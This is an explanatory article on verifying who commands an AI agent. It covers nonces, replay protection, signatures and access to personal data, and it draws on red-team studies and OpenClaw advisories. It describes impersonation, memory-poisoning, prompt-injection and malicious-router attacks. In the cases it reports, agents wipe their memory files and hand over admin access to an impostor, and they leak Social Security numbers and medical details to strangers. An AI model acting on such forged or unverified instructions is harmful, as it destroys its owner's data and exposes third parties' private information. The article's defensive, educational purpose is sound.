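# Verifying who commands an AI agent: nonces, replay protection and access to sensitive personal data

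## Why the text an agent reads does not show who sent it

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools such as email, files, payments or a computer's command line. People direct agents by writing to them. Before an agent acts on a command, someone or something should check who gave it, whether that party is allowed to give it, and whether it is new or a copy of an earlier one. Banks and login systems have dealt with the same questions for decades, and most methods for answering them come from cryptography and predate agents. Agents make the problem harder because the model receives both its owner's commands and the sentences on a web page as text, which anyone can write.

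*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent named Ash, whose owner, Chris, talked to it on Discord. A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, and Ash checked the ID. The researcher next opened a new private channel under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier exchange there, and it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of people. It also accepted a new name and handed over administrative access.

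The impostor's account had the same ID in both channels, so the evidence against the impostor existed both times, but the model happened to use it only once. Several researchers had tried to pass as the owner before one of them found the private-channel route. This suggests that the check worked fairly often, but when it failed, the agent wiped itself.

The study covered six agents, each running on its own virtual machine with an unrestricted command line. They ran under OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat services, memory files and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The team did not follow OpenClaw's own security advice, which assumes that strangers cannot message the agent directly. It set out to find whether failures exist, so the study's cases do not give a failure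 rate.

Impersonation was often unnecessary, because agents carried out most requests from non-owners as long as the request did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the Social Security number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

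### From the owner's message to the tool call

Suppose Chris writes: "Send the March invoice to the accountant." *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions, sets out the pattern that agent software generally follows. A program called the runtime passes the conversation to a model, the model emits tool calls (structured requests to make a tool do something), and the runtime executes them. With a chat service at one end and a mail service at the other, the whole path looks like this:

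1. The chat service delivers Chris's message to the runtime, along with his user ID and display name.
2. The runtime decides whether this sender may set the agent to work. It joins the message to other text, such as standing instructions, memory files and earlier conversation.
3. The runtime sends all of this to the model, often through an intermediary company.
4. The model returns a tool call to email a particular file to a particular address.
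5. The runtime executes the call with a credential that it holds for Chris's mail account.
6. The mail service checks the credential and sends the email.

The mail service has only a valid credential to go on, so it cannot detect whether something went wrong in the first four steps.

Ordinary program code can accept a false sender before the model reads the message. OpenClaw has an optional plugin for the chat service Nextcloud Talk, whose messages carry a fixed sender ID and a display name that users can change. Older versions of the plugin made the same mistake as Ash, because they checked the display name as well as the ID against the list of permitted users. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), an attacker could get past the list by using a permitted user's ID as a display name. NVD's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's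 vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. The developers fixed the flaw within weeks, and OpenClaw's *Security* page now describes a stricter default in which most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message.

A copy of an old message can enter at the same point. Someone who records Chris's message on its way to the runtime can deliver it again tomorrow, and the accountant may get a second invoice.

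Joining texts in the second step causes a different problem, because approving the sender does not approve all the text that accompanies the message. OpenClaw's developers distinguish between who may trigger the agent and what text the model receives. By default, the model's input includes quoted replies and thread history, even from people who could not have triggered the agent themselves. The runtime can also lose track of where text came from. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, OpenClaw stored messages from one agent session to another under the label "user" without recording their origin, so they could pass for the user's own instructions.

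Memory files have the same weakness, and it lasts longer there because OpenClaw loads them into the model's input at the start of every session. The agent also writes to these files itself. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) planted false material in the files of an agent with live Gmail and Stripe connections, then triggered the harmful action, usually in a later session. Across 12 scenarios and four models, the attacks succeeded on average 24.6% of the time with clean files and 64% to 74% of the time with poisoned ones, depending on the kind of file altered. Telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files cut successful plantings from 87% to 5%. It also stopped nearly all legitimate updates, roughly as one would expect if the model cannot tell whose text it is storing.

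To help a model tell who sent each stretch of text, the runtime labels it as coming from the user, a tool or another source, and developers train the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep these categories apart internally. They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activations, using the same passages under every label so that the wording could not reveal it. They then put a whole conversation, including some of the model's own written reasoning, under the user label. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the style of the reasoning passages overrode the label, and the classifier gave them an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning and 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak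 data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion between roles and 70% where it measured the most.

Newer models still give weight to labels that anyone can fake. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems, some running GPT-5.6-Sol or Kimi-K3, in which a lead agent distributes work among four helpers, one with a harmful goal. Each helper could carry a label, such as one showing whether it came from the lead agent's model family. When they swapped these family labels, the lead agent obtained the harmful response nearly three times as often. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

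An altered command can enter between the runtime and the model. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers several companies' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the encrypted connection from the agent and opens a separate one to the model's provider. It therefore handles everything in readable form, and the agent cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute. If the router changes the accountant's address in the tool call, the runtime executes the changed version. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into what they passed on, seventeen touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a private key belonging to the researchers to take cryptocurrency.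 These were cheap or free resellers, so the proportions probably overstate the risk with an established router provider, though its router could also read and change the traffic.

### What cryptography can prove

Authentication means establishing who is asking, as a phone does when it matches its owner's fingerprint. Authorisation means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. An accountant with a valid login, for example, may still have no right to delete the client's files. Ash's private channel lacked authentication. When agents gave emails to people who said they were strangers, authorisation failed, because nobody was pretending to be the owner.

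*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, defines authorisation formally. Put partly into words, for a person *u*, an agent *A*, a permission *p* and a time *t*:

Authorised(*u*, *A*, *p*, *t*) ⇔ *u* owns *A* ∧ *u* has delegated *p* to *A* for a period that includes *t* ∧ *u* has not revoked that delegation

All the conditions must hold. A delegation that ended yesterday fails, and so does a current one that the owner has withdrawn.

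Authentication is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. Two other agents in the Discord study, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both sensibly refused to comply. They then messaged the Discord account to check, and accepted the reply that it was still Andy. Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, because an attacker in control of the account would have given the same reply. Better evidence would be something only the real Andy could produce, which cryptography provides through secret keys.

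A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same value. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, uses the hash of an agent's public key as the agent's identifier, so an attacker cannot simply choose another agent's identifier. But anyone can compute a hash, because it involves no secret, so a hash can show that data match but not who sent them.

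A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that sender and receiver share. The usual kind is HMAC:

tag = HMAC(key, message)

The receiver computes the tag again from the message that arrived and compares it with the tag that was sent. If someone changes "accountant" to another name on the way, the tags no longer match, and nobody without the key can make a new one that does. In aiAuthZ, each user has such a key. A gateway, a program outside the agent's reach that checks tool calls, uses the key to establish whose message led to a call. Because both parties share the key, either could have made the tag, so it can't prove to a third party which of them did.

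A digital signature removes that limitation by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under ATI, for example, an agent signs each request, and the receiving organisation rejects any request without a key before any of its own agents run.

Many everyday credentials are weaker than any of these. A bearer token, such as the one for a Telegram bot, works for whoever holds it. OpenClaw can keep the bot's token in a configuration file, and anyone who copies that file can operate the bot from anywhere.

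None of this automatically protects the whole path. Chris's signature would cover the words he typed, "Send the March invoice to the accountant," but not the tool call, which the model wrote afterwards and Chris has never seen. Even if the signature on his message is valid, the tool call could send the invoice, or the entire mailbox, to somebody else.

### Why a valid signature can be old

A signature check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so the same three inputs always give the same result. A recorded copy of a signed message passes because it is bit-for-bit identical to the original. Replay means presenting a genuine message, token or approval again to get an effect that nobody authorised again. For example, a thief who has recorded Chris's signed payment order can resend it without having Chris's key.

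OpenClaw had this flaw as well, again in its handling of Nextcloud Talk. For each incoming message, the software correctly verified HMAC(secret, random + body), where "random" is a random value sent along with the text. But it kept no lasting record of the messages it had handled. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026) explains that an attacker with a captured message could have it processed again once a time window had passed or the program had restarted. Version 2026.2.25 fixed this by adding a permanent record for each account, which the software checks before it acts. The random value prevents replay only if the receiver records it and refuses to accept it again. A value used this way is called a nonce.

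### Four failures

The cases so far have different causes, even though all of them could be described as "the agent obeyed the wrong instruction". A fix for one often does not fix the others.

A command has a false sender when it did not come from the person it appears to come from. Ash's impostor is a clear example, and the Nextcloud display-name flaw is the same problem in software. Any sound authentication method would have stopped both.

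A copied command is a genuine command used a second time. Authentication does not help, because the right person did send the original.

A stolen credential is worse than a copied command because the thief can write new commands. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines impersonation as passing an identity check with proof of someone else's identity. A thief who holds Chris's signing key can sign a fresh message with a fresh nonce, and every check described so far will accept it. The 17 routers that touched the planted cloud credentials were moving toward this kind of impersonation.

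The fourth failure needs no attacker. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same emails repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and ended up restricting it to unread messages. The authorisation was genuine but was used too often. Each reply was a new message, sent with the right credential by an agent that had permission to send email. The formula for authorisation above would return "true" every time, because it limits the period of validity but not the number of uses. The same repetition could be ruinous if the agent were making payments.

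### Who may see personal data

All four failures concern whether an action should happen. Disclosure also raises the question of who is entitled to see the information. It deserves separate treatment partly because it is hard to undo. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but a stranger who has read someone's diagnosis will still know it.

In the Jarvis case, an agent got this wrong even though it seemed alert to the danger. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny. Jarvis refused to give out the Social Security number when asked for it by name, but then released it to the same person as part of a larger document. Its response depended on how the request was worded. Many privacy laws give health and financial data extra protection, which still applies when the data appear in an email about something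 else, such as returning a pair of shoes.

A list of permitted senders is not enough to protect sensitive data. OpenClaw's developers warn that if several people may message one agent, each of them can steer the same set of permissions, so any of them could potentially extract whatever sensitive files the agent can read. Proving that a request came from Danny would not be enough either. His mailbox also held an email with a personal secret about Natalie, one of the researchers. Danny could read that email himself, but verifying his identity does not determine whether his agent should forward it to a colleague at his request.

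## How a nonce stops a captured command from being used again

Suppose Chris signs the command "transfer 500 dollars to Dana" and his agent delivers it to his bank. Dana keeps a copy. If she sends the copy tomorrow, the signature will still be valid, and a bank that checks only signatures will pay her another 500 dollars. The bank can't refuse a second identical order, because Chris may want to pay Dana twice. A nonce makes each genuine order different. Dana's copy still carries the old nonce, which she can't change without invalidating the signature.

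### Challenges, sender's nonces and counters

If the bank chooses the nonce, the nonce is a challenge, and the transfer needs an extra exchange of messages:

1. Chris's device tells the bank that it has a command to send.
2. The bank generates a random challenge *c*, adds it to a list of unanswered challenges and sends it to the device.
3. The device signs the command and *c* together and returns the result.
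4. The bank checks the signature and looks for *c* on its list. If it finds *c*, it removes it and makes the transfer.

Dana's copy fails at the last step because *c* is no longer on the list. The bank also learns roughly when the device signed, because nobody could have signed *c* before the bank generated it.

If Chris's device chooses the nonce, one message is enough:

1. The device generates a nonce *n*, reads the time *t* from its clock, and signs the command, *n* and *t* together.
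2. It sends the command, *n*, *t* and the signature to the bank.
3. The bank checks the signature, checks that *t* is recent, and looks for *n* in its store of used nonces.
4. If *n* is not there, the bank adds it and makes the transfer.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the bank's tests of *n* and *t* as a formula, in which *N* is the set of used nonces:

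Fresh(*n*, *t*, *N*) = 1 ⇔ *n* ∉ *N* ∧ *t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>

After accepting a command, the verifier adds *n* to *N* and rejects any later command that reuses *n*. The timestamp limits how many nonces the verifier must store. Without it, the bank would have to keep every nonce for as long as Chris's key was valid, which could be years.

A counter needs even less memory. Chris's device numbers its commands, and the bank stores the highest number it has accepted from him and accepts only higher ones. Once the bank has accepted command 41, it rejects any copy of that command. But commands can arrive out of order. If 42 arrives before 41, the bank rejects 41 even though it is genuine.

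Some systems are stricter and accept only the next number in the sequence. Blockchain accounts commonly work this way. This causes conflicts when several programs share an account. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), an agent, its human operator and an automated script that send transactions from one account can pick the same number even without an attack. An attacker can worsen these conflicts, or use them to delay or invalidate a transaction. The survey recommends having one component assign the numbers for each account.

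| Scheme | What the verifier stores | Needs matching clocks | Needs an extra exchange | If the verifier's memory is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Unanswered challenges | No | Yes | It rejects genuine answers |
| Sender's nonce with timestamp | Recently used nonces | Yes | No | It accepts recent copies |
| Counter | Highest number from each sender | No | No | It accepts old copies |

The best argument for challenges is that they are safer if the bank loses its records. If it loses its list of unanswered challenges, it rejects Chris's command and he tries again, but if it loses its store of used nonces, it can accept a replayed command and pay Dana. However, the bank has to be reachable when Chris signs, so challenges are awkward for a command that he sends through a chat service or leaves in a queue for his agent. The extra exchange for each command would also slow down an agent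 that makes thousands of tool calls.

### Needham and Schroeder's protocol and the old session key

In a 1978 paper on authentication in large computer networks, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that uses nonces. Alice wants to talk to Bob, and each shares a secret key with a trusted server. Alice sends the server both names and a nonce. The server replies with a new session key for this conversation only and with her nonce, which shows her that the reply answers her present request. The reply also contains a package that only Bob can decrypt, holding the session key and Alice's name. Alice forwards the package to Bob, who sends her a nonce encrypted with the session key. She shows that she can decrypt it by returning a slightly altered version.

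Three years later, Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco described a replay attack on this protocol. Nothing in Bob's package shows when the server made it, so an attacker who has obtained an old session key can resend the package that went with it. Bob sends his nonce as usual, the attacker decrypts it with the old key and answers correctly, and Bob believes he is talking to Alice. Bob can conclude from the answer that the other party holds the key now, but not that the key is new.

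Alice's nonce protected her but not Bob, who never saw it. Two repairs put something fresh in the package Bob relies on. The login protocol Kerberos adopted the first, which adds a timestamp. In the second, which Needham and Schroeder published in 1987, Bob supplies a nonce at the start and the server includes it in his package.

### Why a challenge must be unpredictable

Bank cards show what an attacker can do with a predictable challenge. In EMV, the system behind chip-and-PIN cards, the shop terminal or cash machine sends the card a 32-bit nonce called the "unpredictable number". In *Chip and Skim*, Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012) found that some manufacturers had generated this number with counters, timestamps or their own algorithms.

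The card shares a secret key *K* with the bank that issued it. In slides for a 2014 version of the paper, Bond and colleagues give the card's answer in roughly this form:

answer = MAC(*K*, amount, country, date, unpredictable number, card's transaction counter, …)

The issuing bank computes the same MAC and approves the payment if the two match. Suppose a criminal has tampered with a shop's terminal and can predict the number a certain cash machine will produce tomorrow afternoon. While a customer pays for lunch, the terminal also requests a response from the card for tomorrow's date, that number and a withdrawal of 200 euros. The criminal loads the response onto a programmable card and uses it at the cash machine at the predicted time. This is a pre-play attack, because the criminal collects the response before the cash machine produces the number. The issuing bank's logs look the same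 as if someone had cloned the customer's card, even though the key never leaves it.

The discovery came from a dispute in which Alex Gambin, an HSBC customer in Malta, contested a series of cash withdrawals. The Register (2012) reported five within an hour, totalling 1,350 euros. While reading the logs, Mike Bond tried to use the unpredictable numbers to tell the pages apart. He published four of them on his research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper: F1246E04, F1241354, F1244328 and F1247348. All four agree in 17 of their 32 bits, and the other 15 looked to him like a counter. Fifteen bits allow only 32,768 values, against about 4.3 billion for 32, and an attacker hardly needs to guess the next value of a counter.

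The team then examined about 1,000 transactions from 20 cash machines and shop terminals, and found uneven numbers in half of the cash machines it had looked at. The sample was small and partly drawn from disputed payments, so it is a poor guide to how common the fault was. But the finding undermined the argument some banks had used to refuse refunds, which was that nobody can clone a chip card, so the customer must be mistaken or lying.

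In the 2014 version, Bond and colleagues also report a deeper flaw in the EMV protocol itself, which better random numbers would not have fixed. The terminal chooses the number, but the issuing bank, which relies on it, is elsewhere. An attacker who can alter what the terminal reports to the bank may not need to predict the number, because he can substitute one for which he already has an answer. It is safer for the party that checks the answer to choose the challenge as well.

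A nonce that the sender chooses only has to be unique, so counting 1, 2, 3 is enough. Even if Dana guesses the next nonce on Chris's device, she still can't sign a command as Chris. But the bank should store each nonce with the sender's identity. Otherwise, another customer could use Chris's next number first, and the bank would reject his command as a copy.

A timestamp is weaker evidence than a challenge of when a transfer was signed, because the bank has to rely on the clock on Chris's device. Someone who borrows his unlocked device for a minute could move its clock forward and collect signed transfers for next week. This would fail if the bank sent challenges, since next week's challenges don't exist yet.

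### How long to remember a nonce, and how long to make it

Let *W* be the greatest age, in seconds, at which the bank still accepts a command, and let *F* be how far a timestamp may run ahead of the bank's clock. The bank needs some allowance for *F* because clocks disagree slightly. When a command with timestamp *t* arrives at time *r* on the bank's clock, it passes the time check if:

*r* − *W* ≤ *t* ≤ *r* + *F*

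The bank can accept this command as early as *t* − *F*, and a copy stays acceptable until *t* + *W*. In the worst case the bank must therefore remember the nonce after first receipt for:

(*t* + *W*) − (*t* − *F*) = *W* + *F*

With *W* = 300 and *F* = 30, the nonce must be kept for 330 seconds. If the clock on Chris's device is 30 seconds fast, a command that arrives at 12:00:00 has the timestamp 12:00:30, and a copy of it will pass the time check until 12:05:30. If a programmer assumes that commands expire 300 seconds after they arrive and deletes the nonce at 12:05:00, Dana has 30 seconds to resend the command and collect a second 500 dollars.

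At 1,000 commands a second, the bank holds 330 × 1,000 = 330,000 nonces. If each is 128 bits (16 bytes), the nonces themselves take up about 5.3 megabytes, which is very little for a modern server. The bank could save a little space by deleting each nonce at exactly *t* + *W*.

*W* probably matters more for its effect on users than for the memory it takes. A short window suits programs on one machine. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that accepts requests timestamped up to 30 seconds in the past or 1 second in the future, so by the same formula it must remember nonces for 31 seconds. A command that waits ten minutes in a queue, or for a person's approval, would expire under either setting.

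The length of the nonce determines how often two genuine commands get the same one by chance. Among *n* nonces there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any given pair of random 128-bit values matches with probability 1/2<sup>128</sup>. As long as the result is small, the chance of at least one match is therefore about:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/2<sup>128</sup> ≈ *n*²/2<sup>129</sup>

For the 330,000 nonces in the bank's store, this comes to about 1.6 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. Over a year at 1,000 commands a second, the chance that any new nonce matches one still in the store is about 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. With random 32-bit nonces, the length of the field on bank cards, the same store would contain about 13 matching pairs at any time.

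If a new nonce happened to match an old one, the bank would mistake a genuine command for a copy and reject it, and Chris's device would sign the command again with another nonce. Short nonces therefore inconvenience customers, but they don't let an attacker like Dana replay a command.

### What the proofs assume

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) prove that their system for robots resists replay, and the proof is useful mainly for its assumptions. A user first signs a mission, such as carrying a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. A language model then plans the robot's actions, and a separate program, the gate, compares each proposed action with the signed mission. The mission includes a nonce, an expiry time and the identifier of one robot. The gate keeps a registry of whether each mission is active, completed, revoked or expired.

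The proof takes the form of a game. A user issues a mission, the robot completes it, and the registry records that. The attacker keeps the signed mission and everything public about how the robot carried it out, and wins if the gate ever accepts the same mission again. Provided the registry is correct and permanent, and the gate consults it, the attacker's chance of winning is:

Adv<sup>replay</sup> = 0

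An attacker who replays a captured command already has a genuine signature, but the gate rejects the command because the registry lists its mission as completed. The replay has exactly zero chance of success, whereas cryptographic results usually leave the attacker a tiny chance of forging a signature, because this argument uses no cryptography. The argument is correct, but it relies on an assumption about the registry, and nearly everything that could go wrong in practice would make that assumption false.

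Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make the same dependence visible as a separate term. Their system uses a zero-knowledge proof, with which an agent can show that it satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts that make this true. They bound an attacker's chance of a successful replay roughly as follows:

Adv<sup>replay</sup> ≤ Adv<sup>proof</sup> + ε<sub>gateway</sub>

Adv<sup>proof</sup> is the chance of getting the system to accept a proof of a false statement, and it is negligible. The term ε<sub>gateway</sub> is the probability that the gateway fails to keep or check its list of used nonces properly. It depends on ordinary software engineering, and the paper gives no value for it.

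The tests of AuthGuard-R also provide little evidence about that term. Chepuri and Srivastava tried eleven hand-made attacks on their prototype, and only one was a replay. The gate blocked it, but a check for physical safety alone let it through because the repeated delivery was physically safe.

### Nonces that the signature does not protect

Suppose Chris's device signs only the words "transfer 500 dollars to Dana" and sends the nonce alongside. Dana can replace the nonce with an unused one, and the bank will find both the nonce and the signature valid and pay. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn of the same mistake with zero-knowledge proofs, where an attacker could reuse an old proof with a new nonce unless the proof is tied to its original nonce. In their prototype, the nonce and the timestamp are part of the public statement that each proof covers, so changing either makes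 the proof fail.

OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind in the code that receives phone-call events from Twilio, a company that connects software to the telephone network. Twilio signs its requests, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026), OpenClaw recognised repeats by a header value that the signature did not cover. An attacker with a recorded request could change that header, and OpenClaw would treat the copy as new.

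Two related flaws are easier to overlook because the attacker changed something that did not affect the signature check. The phone service Plivo sends requests whose web address contains a list of parameters. OpenClaw sorted the parameters before checking the signature, so their order did not affect that check, but it detected repeats by hashing the address exactly as it arrived. OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026) explains that an attacker could reorder the parameters and get a copy past the replay check.

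With a third phone service, Telnyx, the weak point was the signature. Base64 and Base64URL are two ways of writing the same binary data as text, and they differ in only a few characters. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41351* (2026), OpenClaw accepted a signature in either form but treated the two forms as different requests. An attacker could therefore reuse a captured request by rewriting its signature in the other form.

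OpenClaw's developers have fixed all three flaws. A sound general rule is to check for repeats using the decoded value that the signature check verified, never the raw text that arrived. In each case OpenClaw had both a signature check and a replay check, so a reviewer who only confirmed that both existed would have missed the flaw.

### Two copies at the same moment

Dana doesn't have to wait until tomorrow. She can send two copies of the command within the same millisecond, and a careless bank may process them like this:

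1. Process A looks for nonce *n* in the store and does not find it.
2. Process B looks for nonce *n* in the store and does not find it.
3. Process A adds *n* and transfers 500 dollars.
4. Process B adds *n* and transfers 500 dollars.

Each process has followed the rules. The remedy is to combine the search and the addition into one atomic step, which no other process can interrupt. Databases offer a standard operation that adds *n* unless it is already there and reports whether it did so. Only the process that succeeds in adding *n* may make the transfer.

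AuthGuard-R's published procedure looks up the mission near the beginning but updates the registry only at the end, after several other checks. Two copies of a one-time action could therefore both get through unless a programmer adds a lock or something similar. Commey's system uses a lock that lets through one request at a time. This closes the gap completely, but requests from different agents have to wait for each other, so one slow program can delay all the others.

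Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, reports the largest replay test among these systems. Leong built a gate that requires a single-use token before an agent may carry out a risky tool call. The test resubmitted each of 452 tokens immediately after its first use, and the gate rejected every reuse. This shows that the basic check works, but because the check is deterministic, repeating it 452 times in the same conditions establishes little more than the first few trials did. The test also ran in a single process, and Leong lists simultaneous requests as untested. A thousand pairs of simultaneous requests, spread over several processes, would have been a much harder test.

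The order in which the bank records the nonce and makes the transfer also matters. If the bank makes the transfer first and crashes before it records *n*, Dana's copy will succeed. If it records *n* first and crashes before making the transfer, Chris's money doesn't move, and the bank will reject his original command if he resends it. Losing a transfer is usually better than making it twice. If the nonces and the account balances are in one database, the bank can avoid both problems by writing them in a single transaction, so that either both changes take effect or neither does.

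When an action, such as sending an email, happens on somebody else's system, a single transaction is impossible. After a crash, Chris's agent may not know whether the action took place. If it asks for a new token and acts again, as agents did in the tests in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), no nonce check will catch the repeat.

### Separate memories

A busy bank spreads its work over several servers. If it has four, and each stores only the nonces it has received itself, Dana can send a copy of the command to each server that has not yet handled it. Chris then pays her 2,000 dollars instead of 500. *aiAuthZ*, whose signed messages carry a nonce, warns about this problem. Its gateway can keep used nonces in the memory of one process, which is enough if only one process is running. An operator who later runs several gateway processes must connect them to a shared store, or they will accept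 replays while appearing to reject them. The fault would not show in ordinary use, because honest users don't send copies.

Another solution is to name the recipient in the signed command. A robot that runs AuthGuard-R compares the identifier in the mission with its own and refuses a mission meant for another robot. Robots can then safely keep separate registries, because a copied command works on only one robot. Chepuri and Srivastava also wanted to prevent permission for one robot from setting another in motion, since a small service robot and an industrial arm may both accept the command "move object". The robot has to get its identifier from a trusted source of its own, because an attacker could change one sent over the network.

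Signatures meant for different purposes also need to be kept separate. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends that every signed instruction have a unique nonce, a strict expiry time and domain separation, which means that the signer adds a fixed label for the system or type of message. The label stops anyone from reusing a signature made for one system on another that has never seen the nonce.

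### Restarts and restored backups

A program that keeps used nonces only in working memory loses them when it restarts. According to GitLab's advisory, this was part of the Nextcloud Talk flaw in OpenClaw. An attacker who can crash the program doesn't need to wait for a restart.

In Commey's system, an agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a program called the broker, and it signs each request with a timestamp and a 128-bit nonce. Before accepting a request, the broker appends the nonce to a log and waits for the operating system to sync the log to disk. After a restart, the broker refuses any request signed before it started again.

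That refusal isn't enough by itself because the broker accepts timestamps up to one second in the future. For example, a request could arrive at 12:00:00.0 with the timestamp 12:00:00.9, and the broker could crash and be running again by 12:00:00.5. A copy of that request would then appear to date from after the restart, but the broker would catch it by checking the log on disk.

Commey found the restart gap in an earlier version of the system while building attacks and reviewing the code. Of the 74 scripted attacks on the finished version, two succeeded only when the freshness checks were off: an ordinary replay and a replay across a restart. The system was a prototype on one Mac, and the tests used scripted requests instead of a real agent.

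Writing to disk accounts for most of the overhead. Authentication, including the write to the replay log, takes about 3.6 of the 4.0 milliseconds needed for a request that does nothing. With up to 16 clients at once, the broker completed about 300 small file reads a second, which is more than one coding agent will usually need. A bank handling 1,000 commands a second would have to group them and write each group's nonces to disk together before accepting any command in the group.

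Restoring a backup is harder to guard against than a restart. Suppose the bank's server fails at noon and an engineer restores the disk as it was at 11:58. The store of used nonces is intact and readable, but it lacks the nonces used in the last two minutes, and commands from those minutes are still recent enough to pass the time check. Challenges have the same problem. If a challenge in the backup was unanswered at 11:58 but answered before noon, the bank will accept the same answer again.

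Chepuri and Srivastava therefore qualify their theorem. If a crash can return the registry to an earlier state, replay resistance requires stable storage, a monotonic counter or a checkpoint on a trusted remote machine. A monotonic counter can only go up, even when someone restores the disk. The gate can save the counter's value with each new version of the registry, then detect a restored registry because its saved value is lower than the counter's current value. They add that a random nonce is not enough if the system has no record of which missions it has completed. None of the replay tests described here included a restored backup.

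As a simple precaution, the bank's server can refuse all commands until 330 seconds after the failure. By then, every command whose records might have been lost will have expired. A service that issues its own tokens can also create a new signing key each time it starts, which makes all older tokens invalid. The bank can't do that with Chris's key, because his device holds it.

### Wrong clocks

Leong also tested the gate's time check on records that enter an agent's memory with a MAC, a nonce and a time limit of 300 seconds. The gate rejected all 150 records that were 400 seconds old and all 150 that carried a used nonce. In a separate set of attacks, however, it accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future. The gate had calculated the record's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time, which gave −600 seconds, below the limit of 300.

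The gate set a value for *W* in the earlier formula but no limit on *F*, so no finite memory would have been long enough. A record dated a year ahead would have stayed acceptable for a year. Leong's repair rejects anything dated more than 5 seconds ahead, so 305 seconds of memory is enough. Only someone who held the signing key could have exploited the flaw directly, but a device with a badly wrong clock could have produced a future-dated record by accident, and anyone could then have copied it.

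The verifier's own clock can fail too. Suppose the bank's clock jumps forward by an hour. The bank now rejects every genuine command as too old, and its cleanup routine deletes every stored nonce because they all seem to have expired. When an engineer corrects the clock, commands from the last few minutes count as fresh again, and the bank has no record of which ones it has already carried out. The bank can prevent this by recording the latest timestamp for which it has deleted nonces and rejecting any command with that timestamp or an earlier one, whatever the clock shows. After a forward jump, it would then reject genuine commands for most of an hour, but it would not pay Dana twice.

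## Checking the sender of each command outside the model

Signatures and nonces protect an agent only if something checks them. The simplest arrangement is to give the model a standing instruction such as "obey only Chris" and let it judge who is speaking. The alternative is a gateway that checks each tool call in ordinary code, on a machine the agent cannot change.

### Why a model cannot settle who is speaking

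Leong gave agents a tool for deleting files and placed requests in their memory to delete a directory. Some requests imitated an official system notice. Others were casual notes from a colleague, who claimed no authority and said the directory held old scratch files. Each of the ten models followed the casual note in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, and six followed it more often than the forged notice. Their instructions did not forbid deletion, so the models broke no rule, but they acted on text without knowing who had written it.

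Telling a model to examine a request first helps some models, but the wording of the instruction can reverse the result. With one instruction, GPT-4.1-mini called the forged notice suspect in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. With a longer one that ended by telling it to proceed, it raised no suspicion and deleted files in all 150. Seven of the ten models never deleted anything under either instruction. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also flagged a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, so its caution doesn't show that it can tell real notices from forged ones.

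The first version of Leong's paper, from August 2026, claimed that GPT-4.1-mini recognised forgeries and obeyed them anyway in nearly every trial. Leong withdrew this claim in October because the keyword search behind it had mostly matched sentences in which the model denied that anything was forged. The withdrawal doesn't affect the main conclusion that a model cannot establish from a text whether a claim of authority inside it is genuine. Even a much better model couldn't do this, because a genuine message from Chris and a perfect forgery contain the same words.

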